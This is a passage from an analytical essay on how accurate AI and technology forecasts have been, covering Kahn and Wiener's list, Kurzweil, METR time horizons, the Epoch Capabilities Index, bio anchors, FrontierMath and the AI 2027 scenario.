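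Rodney Brooks's January 2018 predictions also covered conversational programs and robots. He expected no conversational program to keep track of a long context and avoid obvious patterns in a laboratory demonstration before 2023, or in a product before 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If it counts, it came only weeks before his date for a demonstration but more than two years before his date for a product. His more cautious predictions about robots have held up better. He did not expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030, or an affordable robot that could get around almost any American home before 2035. Those dates could still prove too early or too late, but slow progress on folding laundry supports his caution so far.

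### Why the larger collections disagree

A few famous predictions can't show whether leaders or critics are usually right, and the people who have checked longer lists disagree. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on LessWrong, found that forecasts about 2025 mostly expected too much. Of the twelve it graded, one was correct (Marcus's), one was partly correct, and nine of the other ten were too optimistic. In AI Forecast Ledger, one of the five settled forecasts succeeded. Todd, reviewing the 18 months to October 2026, found that almost everyone had expected too little. Only company leaders had predicted things too early, and only slightly, as what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. Amodei's 90% prediction fits that pattern if it is judged by what happened at Anthropic.

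Part of the disagreement comes from when people check the forecasts. Suppose nine forecasters each predict a different year, from 2022 to 2030, for an achievement that happens in 2026. Their average prediction is exactly right. But someone who checks at the end of 2025 can grade only the four whose dates have passed, and all four were too early. The four who named 2027 to 2030 look fine until 2026, when they all turn out to be too late. The LessWrong review graded forecasts for 2025, before the mathematical breakthroughs, while Todd was writing a few weeks after Navier–Stokes.

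The samples also differ. *2025 in AI predictions* collected notable statements, and its writer acknowledges that people who make notable predictions about the next year or so tend to expect something impressive. A website that looks for the boldest forecasts will have even more of this bias. Todd relied largely on surveys and panels, which have less of it. Todd also mostly compared test scores and revenue, while the other lists include claims about replacing workers, such as a prediction that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

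Marking forecasts only as true or false also ignores how close they came. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* correctly marks this false, and the forecast's Brier score is 0.36. Someone who gave it a 1% chance would have scored almost perfectly for that year. But OpenAI announced its solution about eight months after the deadline, so McLau's forecast was much closer to the actual date than that of the researchers who said 2054.

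The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids some of these problems by publishing about ten predictions each year and grading all of them in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, it lists 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Many of the predictions were about unlikely events, such as a particular merger collapsing, so 50% is the wrong baseline for judging them. The writers grade their own predictions, but they publish their reasons.

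Their accuracy varied by subject. In a count of the forecasts made up to 2024, with half credit for partly correct ones, predictions about products and companies' behaviour scored 75% and those about research 63%. Predictions about geopolitics and investment scored only 38% each, though there were just four forecasts in each group. The writers say their misses usually had the direction right and the date wrong. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022.

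### What each side has to gain

The leaders of AI companies have the same reasons to predict early dates as the makers of driverless cars did. They also see unreleased models, so they may know more than their critics. It can be hard to tell whether an early prediction reflects those incentives or that knowledge. Redwood Research gave Amodei credit for making a checkable prediction, but was troubled that he then called it true without a clear correction. It recommended trusting official, precisely defined figures over remarks in interviews.

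Company leaders' forecasts about jobs are a partial test of whether incentives shape predictions, because the incentives changed. In 2025 Altman warned that whole categories of job could disappear, and Amodei warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar work. By May 2026, when their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, both men had softened their predictions. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* quotes Altman as "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly entry-level jobs would disappear. In *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (Wolfe, 2026), David Autor suggests that the leaders may have noticed that the labour market wasn't collapsing, or realised that it was bad business to say their product would destroy the economy. The evidence is consistent with both explanations.

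Amodei now argues that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. This is the radiologists' formula with $s = 0.9$. Everyone keeps their job only if customers want ten times as much of the work, whereas radiology would need only a 56% increase.

Critics also have incentives, though fewer people examine them. A writer whose readers want scepticism gains little by reporting that a machine has done something remarkable, and can look right for years by attacking the most extravagant forecasts and making few predictions with specific dates. Futurism, for example, used Clinton's failed prediction to dismiss the whole "tech industry elite" as "desperate PR men".

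Asked about his record in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That would be a small error in a ten-year forecast, but it is at least as long as the whole period covered by the forecasts he and his rivals made about the next six or twelve months.

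## Do long-run trends forecast better than judgements about particular tasks?

The biggest errors so far came from people judging when machines would manage a particular task. By contrast, extending the trend in chess programs' ratings would have given a forecast that was only a few years out. One success could be luck, so it helps to look at larger collections of technology forecasts.

### A hundred forecasts from 1967

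In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports ratings of every item by eight people with scientific and industrial experience. The scale ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking. About 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower.

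About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. The panel gave some of its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright thinks the computing forecasts did well because the basic components of computers kept improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate. Lower costs let more people experiment, which kept the trend going.

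But a hundred forecasts in nine fields is only about eleven per field. If every forecast had the same 45% chance of coming true, a field of eleven would still get nine or more right about 1.5% of the time, and at least one of nine such fields would do so about 13% of the time. Luck is a possible explanation, though not the most likely. The review also compares fields rather than forecasting methods, and someone could predict that businesses would use computers everywhere without extrapolating a trend.

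*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) raises other objections. Nobody asked experts in 1967 how likely each innovation seemed, so it is hard to tell which forecasts were obvious. Many forecasts were so vague that the judges disagreed about whether they had come true. Averaging ratings on a five-step scale is also technically improper, though Muehlhauser doubts that it changed the results much.

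Whatever the right pass rate is, Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They also published a list of "less likely" innovations and gave odds for those that ran as high as 5 to 1, or 83%, so they must have thought the main hundred likelier still. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was

$$0.45 \times 0.1^2 + 0.55 \times 0.9^2 = 0.45$$

compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, on which a "great likelihood" could be as low as 65%. That would still give a score of 0.29.

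Extending trends would not have corrected the list's predictions outside computing. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that someone who projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large area where they would have expected too little. In transport, for example, the cruising speed of airliners rose from about 200 mph in the mid-1930s to nearly 600 by 1960, and they fly no faster today.

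### Which methods get the date right

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compares methods more directly. It examined nine attributes of each forecast and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

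By the time of the study, more of the events predicted by experts had happened than of those predicted from trends. Expert judgement therefore seems better for predicting whether something will happen, and trends seem better for predicting when. Simon and Newell's chess forecast fits this pattern, since a computer did become world champion, but thirty years late.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the data did not show why.

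The main weakness of this comparison is that people can extend a trend only where somebody has measured something for years, and such quantities often change gradually. Someone asked when a computer will write a great novel has no such measurements to extend. Trend forecasts may therefore do better partly because they are made on easier questions. A fairer test would apply both methods to the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament came close to this, and its typical participant was no more accurate than a forecast that existing trends would continue.

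A related 2012 study for the Pentagon also found that trends predicted timing better, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The 2012 study adds little independent support, because its author, Carie Mullins, also worked on the 2013 paper.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each extended curves of computing power per dollar and also predicted what people would do with the computers. Their forecasts are a natural test because each man made both kinds.

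| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer does 10 trillion operations a second | 2010 | Met by 2003 |
| Moravec, 1988 | A $1,000 personal computer does the same | 2030 | Met by about 2017, counting the graphics chip |
| Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized robots do simple chores such as dusting | 2010 | Missed, and still rare |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $1,000 computer does a trillion calculations a second | 2009 | Met, counting the graphics chip |
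| Kurzweil, 1999 | Supercomputers do 20,000 trillion a second | 2009 | Met in 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | People create most text by speaking | 2009 | Missed, and still untrue |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Phones that translate conversations are in common use | 2009 | Missed, Skype began testing this in 2014 |

The hardware forecasts were good but not precise. Moravec's date for personal computers was about thirteen years too late. The fastest supercomputer of late 2009 was about one-eleventh as fast as Kurzweil had predicted, but supercomputers were improving so quickly that they reached the predicted speed four years later. When something grows exponentially, a forecast can be far off on the level and still be close on the date.

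The forecasts about how people would use computers did worse. The one about dictation failed mainly because of people's habits, since most people went on typing even after computers became good at transcribing speech in the 2010s. Knowing the exact speed of a 2009 computer would not have helped Kurzweil foresee that. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. The hardware curves, by contrast, were fairly accurate but helped with few of the questions that most people cared about.

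Kurzweil rated his own record much more generously, counting 78% of his predictions as exactly right and 3% as wrong, according to Hinesight, a blog by the futurist Andy Hines. Hines and colleagues had scored their own forecasts at about 67%, and Hines was surprised to reread that Albright's outside panel had judged fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's correct. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the forecasts were different. Stuart Armstrong, who had studied AI predictions with Sotala, later had volunteers score Kurzweil's predictions. They rated the ones for 2009 much more harshly than Kurzweil had, and judged more than half of those for 2019 to be false.

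Miles Brundage, who made the bet with Gary Marcus, published AI forecasts for 2017 and later reviewed them. Brundage's best forecasts were those where there was a quantity to extrapolate. This is one person's review of one year, but it is useful because the same person, with the same skill and knowledge, made the forecasts with and without a quantity to extrapolate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

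The best-known trend in AI today is METR's time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR calculates it. Skilled people first do the tasks, most of which involve software, and METR records how long they take. Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time $t$, which one can write as

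$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a system has a time horizon of one hour and $\beta$ is 0.7. It would succeed at about 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and about 20% of those that take four hours. Its 80% time horizon is therefore only 15 minutes. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system can reliably do tasks that take a person an hour, or that the system itself takes an hour to do them.

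Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading systems against their release dates, using a scale for the horizons on which equal distances represent equal multiples. If the points lie near a straight line, the horizon is doubling at regular intervals.

### From seven months to about four

When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They would grow tenfold in a year at that rate, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

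A forecaster who had extended the seven-month trend from one hour would have expected, twenty months later,

$$2^{20/7} \approx 7 \text{ hours}$$

Getting from one hour to 27 in that time implies a doubling time of

$$\frac{20}{\log_2 27} \approx 4.2 \text{ months}$$

The trend forecast was right that horizons would grow exponentially, but its estimate was too low by a factor of almost four. The error seems less serious when measured in time. At the old rate, horizons would have reached 27 hours about 33 months after March 2025, but they reached that length 13 months earlier.

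The 4.2-month figure is rough because the tasks changed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original set, so the March 2025 and November 2026 results come from different tests. Rounding also has a small effect, since the best horizon in March 2025 was closer to 50 minutes, which gives 4.0 months. Doubling every 3.6 months from one hour would have produced about 47 hours by November, so either the faster rate began partway through the period or the new tasks give lower readings.

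METR had already changed some of its tasks in January 2026 and then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, which is mildly reassuring, although those margins were wide. In April Lee could still reasonably suspect that the apparent speed-up was a statistical artefact.

METR averages the times of the people who succeed at a task and treats the result as exact, ignoring people who gave up and tasks that nobody finished. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), by a LessWrong writer who uses the name ErnestScribbler, is the best check on these human times. ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with these uncertainties included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%,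 and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

Doubling times are more reliable because they depend only on ratios. If METR overstated all human times by the same factor $c$, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but

$$\log_2(ch) = \log_2 c + \log_2 h$$

so the whole line would move up without getting steeper. This protection disappears if the error affects only the newer, longer tasks. If the 27 hours alone were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the true figure would be about 12 or 62 hours, and the doubling time since March 2025 would be 5.6 or 3.4 months. Even the slower of these is faster than seven. ErnestScribbler also mentions a bias that outsiders can't test, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. They would have finished sooner, making the newest horizons too short and the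 measured growth too slow.

Other critics object to what METR is measuring. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and the human testers a small, biased sample. METR had itself noted that its tasks differ from real work in that a computer can score all of them, no other AI agents are involved, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, but the objection is a good reason not to read 27 hours as "more than three days of somebody's job". It is a weaker reason to doubt the growth rate, unless AI is improving at real work at a different pace.

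### A second measure of the same speed-up

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on any single set of tasks. It combines more than fifty benchmarks, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. The index gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $a_b$, chosen so that

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

comes as close as possible to the scores that models really got. Two models don't have to take the same tests, as long as other models link the tests together. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them.

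In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier type of model. Someone who extended the older trend in September 2024 would have predicted about 146 for November 2026. The actual record was 174, so the forecast would have been too low by about two years of progress at the new rate.

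The newer trend did better, over a much shorter period. Using record scores up to June 2026, Epoch AI projected a score of 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% chance of a result between 164.5 and 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released three days before that date, scored 174, just inside the top of the range. An error of six points, or five months of progress, is a decent result for a straight line. Progress was also uneven. No model released between June and mid-August beat the June record, so by mid-August the record was about two points below the trend line.

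An earlier estimate by Epoch AI had progress speeding up in April 2024, from 8 to 15 points a year. In both estimates the pace roughly doubles, but the dates differ, so the change can't be dated exactly even in hindsight. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

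The two measures also agree fairly well. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the index goes with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, very close to the 4.2 months calculated from METR's figures. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the rule comes from models that METR had tested, but it does suggest that the speed-up isn't just a result of METR's new tasks.

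### Are the trends visible in real work?

Reasoning models improved largely through reinforcement learning, in which a program practises and gets a reward for success. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check, and its measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics.

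METR's new tests support the warning. Models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that when Epoch AI gave six models some of its own employees' work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two at the top of Epoch's index.

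These tests show that models are worse at open-ended work, but not how fast the models are improving. The best figures on that come from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

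Naam estimates from figures like these that AI can handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success, and that the horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted, so the gap was widening.

The choice of an 80% success rate matters a lot. If we apply METR's formula to OpenAI's two pairs of success rates, using about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, the 50% horizon rises from roughly 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October. It doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The calculation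 is crude, especially for the 80% figures, which lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

Naam is right that benchmarks greatly overstate how much work people can safely hand over, and probably right that reliability is improving slowly. Neither point shows that the benchmark trend is an illusion. An average also hides large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training and 25% of the time at writing software to run a model, so even a correct forecast of the average would have been badly wrong for both tasks.

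### When trends hold and how they break

Extending a trend works best over a year or two, when the quantity has been measured consistently and the causes of the trend are still operating. Over longer periods, an error in the rate compounds. Doubling every 4.2 months rather than every 7 gives a result nearly 4 times as large after 20 months and 14 times as large after 40. This probably explains some of the advantage short-range forecasts had in Fye and colleagues' study.

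A trend also lasts only as long as whatever drives it. Chess programs' ratings rose steadily because computers kept getting faster. AI progress relies partly on more computing power, which Globaia says is growing fivefold a year. Five more years at that rate would mean about 3,000 times as much. Companies may be unable to pay for that or find the electricity, and progress would then slow unless better methods made up the difference.

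It could also speed up again if AI takes over more of the research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that its progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how alarmed some forecasters became. Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

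Before September 2024 the index was rising by about 6 points a year. The rate then more than doubled, which forecasters could not have predicted from the earlier scores alone. They would have had to know that companies were training models to reason at length, and to judge how much this would help. Even trend forecasts therefore depend on judgement about methods, though judging how much a method will help is a narrower question than when a machine will do a particular job.

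## Can a trend tell when a machine will do a particular task?

In 1983 a forecaster could estimate when a computer would beat the world chess champion because the champion's rating was known, and so was the rate at which programs' ratings were rising. Most tasks have no equivalent of the champion's rating. A chart of test scores may show roughly how well AI will score in 2028, but someone still has to decide what score would mean that a machine can organise a wedding.

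Suppose a measure of capability stands at $C_0$ and rises by $r$ a year, and the task becomes possible when it reaches $C^*$. The wait is then

$$t = \frac{C^* - C_0}{r}$$

Past data provide $C_0$ and $r$, but $C^*$ is usually a guess. If the guess is wrong by $e$, the predicted date is wrong by $e/r$ years, so the same error shifts the date less when progress is fast. On Epoch AI's capability index, a 14-point error in $C^*$ shifts the date by one year at the recent pace and by more than two years at the pace before September 2024.

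### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to estimate such a threshold is the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report "Biological Anchors". Cotra started with the number of arithmetic operations available for training an AI system. Training GPT-3, the most advanced system at the time, had taken about $10^{23}$ operations. Cotra then estimated how fast the number available would grow, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the number needed for the same result. Multiplying the two growth factors gives the growth in "effective compute".

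The next step was to estimate how much computing it would take to train a machine as capable as a person. Nobody knew, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology, for example that such a machine would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain, and took a weighted average. In simplified form, if training needs $F^*$ operations, $F_0$ are available now and effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait is

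$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(F^*/F_0)}{\log_{10} g}$$

The median date was about 2053. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was right that AI would improve mainly through more computing, and was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Cotra didn't account for companies also training each model for longer. The biggest error was expecting algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when the later estimate is 200%.

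Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to match one well-known program halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra suspected that progress would be faster on a narrow test with a clear score than towards a machine with broad abilities, so she lowered the rate. The adjustment was reasonable, but later research showed it went in the wrong direction, because algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

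Computing has grown 3.6-fold a year. At that pace, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year with Cotra's rate for algorithms and almost 11-fold with the later estimate. If human-level AI needed ten billion times as much effective compute as GPT-3, the wait would be 15 years at the slower rate and just under 10 at the faster one. The error makes a bigger difference if spending slows down, because algorithms then have to supply more of the growth.

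The report's curve clearly failed, though it was supposed to be the easier half. The threshold is still untested. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biological guesses fit how far AI seems to have come and how far it seems to have left to go, but that is only an impression. Nobody can yet say 2053 is wrong either, but it looks too late because most forecasters now give earlier dates, including Cotra, who had moved to 2040 by 2022.

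### Two lines through FrontierMath

Benchmarks let anyone try the same exercise on a smaller scale. The best score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 2% in November 2024, 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Suppose a forecaster had only the first two scores. The record had risen by 38 points in 13 months, so a straight line gives, nine months later,

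$$40 + 38 \times \frac{9}{13} \approx 66\%$$

The alternative is to draw the line through the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of problems solved. The log-odds are −3.89 at 2% and −0.41 at 40%, a rise of 0.268 a month. Nine more months bring them to 2.01, and converting back gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2.01}} \approx 88\%$$

Fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the scores usually works better than fitting one to the scores themselves, because problems differ in difficulty. At first, a better model solves only a few more of the easiest problems. Later, many problems are just out of reach, and a similar improvement solves many of them. Near the top, only a few hard ones remain. Steady progress therefore produces an S-shaped curve, which becomes a straight line when the scores are converted to log-odds. Epoch AI's capability index relies on the same assumption. A straight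 line through the scores themselves also eventually passes 100%.

But the three scores don't come from the same test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the problem set grew from 180 private problems to 290, and that in November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text per problem because they kept reaching the limit. The largest change came in June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removed another five, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). About 43% of the set had been faulty, and the 94% score almost certainly comes from the corrected version.

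If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score before June was about 57%, and a score of 40% meant solving 70% of the sound problems. This is an upper limit on the effect of the errors, and probably an overestimate, since some of them must have been minor. The forecast also depends on the starting point, and a forecaster could just as sensibly have started a month later, from the 24% that OpenAI announced for o3.

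| Starting score | Problems counted | Straight line | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, November 2024 | All | 66% | 88% |
| 2%, November 2024 | Sound ones only | 116% | 98% |
| 24%, December 2024 | All | 52% | 54% |
| 24%, December 2024 | Sound ones only | 91% | 85% |

The 88% was therefore partly luck. A forecaster who used log-odds but started a month later would have said 54%, and would have been wrong mainly because the test had faults that nobody had counted. Epoch AI didn't know about most of them either. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be cautious. It also found that models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once. That is almost exactly the share that later proved sound, so many of the problems that seemed too hard for AI were probably faulty.

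### From a score to a job

Even someone who had forecast the FrontierMath score perfectly could not have inferred from it when AI would do a mathematician's work. A model answers each problem with a short program that returns the solution, often a whole number, and a computer checks that solution. A mathematician also has to find a question worth asking, prove the answer and explain the proof to others.

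An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's geometry conjecture in May 2026, before published scores showed that AI had mastered the FrontierMath test. Epoch AI was still using the old version of the test at the time, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the record on that version as 50%. OpenAI's unreleased model may have been better than that. But someone in 2025 might reasonably have guessed that AI would have to master FrontierMath before it could settle famous open questions, and the published scores would then have led them to expect the disproof later than it came.

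Scores have since approached the maximum, with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reporting 98% on the hardest tier. Burnham (2026), in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, introduces a replacement made up of 68 significant problems by Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. We can't tell from a score of 98% on the old test which of these problems a machine will solve next.

Averaging over many tests doesn't solve this problem either. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but behind it on software, 164 to 167. A company choosing an AI programmer by overall score would have bought the model that scored lower on software.

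### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) went much further and turned trends into a dated scenario. In it, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which leads to superintelligence by early 2028. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had some credibility as a forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of his co-authors, says his 2021 scenario for the next five years got most things right, although he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and it happened in 2022.

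The title of AI 2027 has misled many readers. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. This is common when a forecast has a long tail, because the less likely later years can together hold more than half of the probability. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with events up to February 2026.

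| Quantity | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon | As in their model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| The same, using the graph they published | As in the graph | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

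The last two rows differ because the published graph contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo report both figures, but readers in 2025 had only the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade. Overall, they concluded that the quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A note added in July raised this to about 75%. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, such as the prediction that agents would impress in demonstrations but bungle ordinary errands. One later miss was the prediction that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort in mid-2026.

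The graders estimated new dates by dividing the scenario's timeline by the measured pace of progress. The scenario's decisive year, 2027, runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those become 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. These dates are only as reliable as the scenario's guess about how capable AI must be before it can take over the research, which the grading doesn't test. By August, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, was saying openly that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite one would.

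The group has changed its dates because of revised opinions about the threshold as well as new data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He assumed that horizons double every four months, so this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

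| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | A company would sooner lose its programmers than its AI | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | A company would sooner rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 | 2027 |

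Newspaper readers would have found these forecasts confusing. In January, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article based on *The Guardian*, reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind and now expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s. Ten months later, the group expected a more demanding milestone in 2027.

The November change came mostly from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. They reasonably concluded that the error came from their model rather than from bad luck.

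I am more cautious about the new date than they are. In February and August, they judged that AI was helping AI research less than the scenario had predicted. In November, they put the resulting speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. The real speed-up can't have changed that much in three months, so at least one of the estimates was poor, and METR said it would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. Several of their methods for turning the speed-up into a date give 2027 or 2028, but these methods rely on much of the same evidence from one company. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a fully automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. Cotra, who now works at METR, told Mother Jones that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

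### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra published a list of predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence. It includes both numbers and named tasks for the end of that year, which allows a direct comparison between the two. The ranges in the table run from her 20th to her 80th percentile.

| Measure | January | Forecast for December | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours (15 to about 40) | Up to 27 hours in November |
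| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 174 in November |
| FrontierMath, main set | About 41% | About 80% | 94% in September |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion ($60–300 billion) | Over $100 billion by July, without xAI |

All four will probably end up too low, but none by much. The index forecast was five points too low, or about four months of progress. By early March, Cotra thought her time-horizon forecast was clearly too conservative. METR then changed its tasks, and on the new ones the November figure is close to the original 24 hours. So far, her January forecast has held up better than her March criticism of it. For 2025, nearly all her benchmark forecasts were too high, while her revenue forecast was much too low.

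Cotra named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave each easier task about an 80% chance and each harder one about 20%. She judged the outcomes herself, as of 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Verdict | Harder task (20%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
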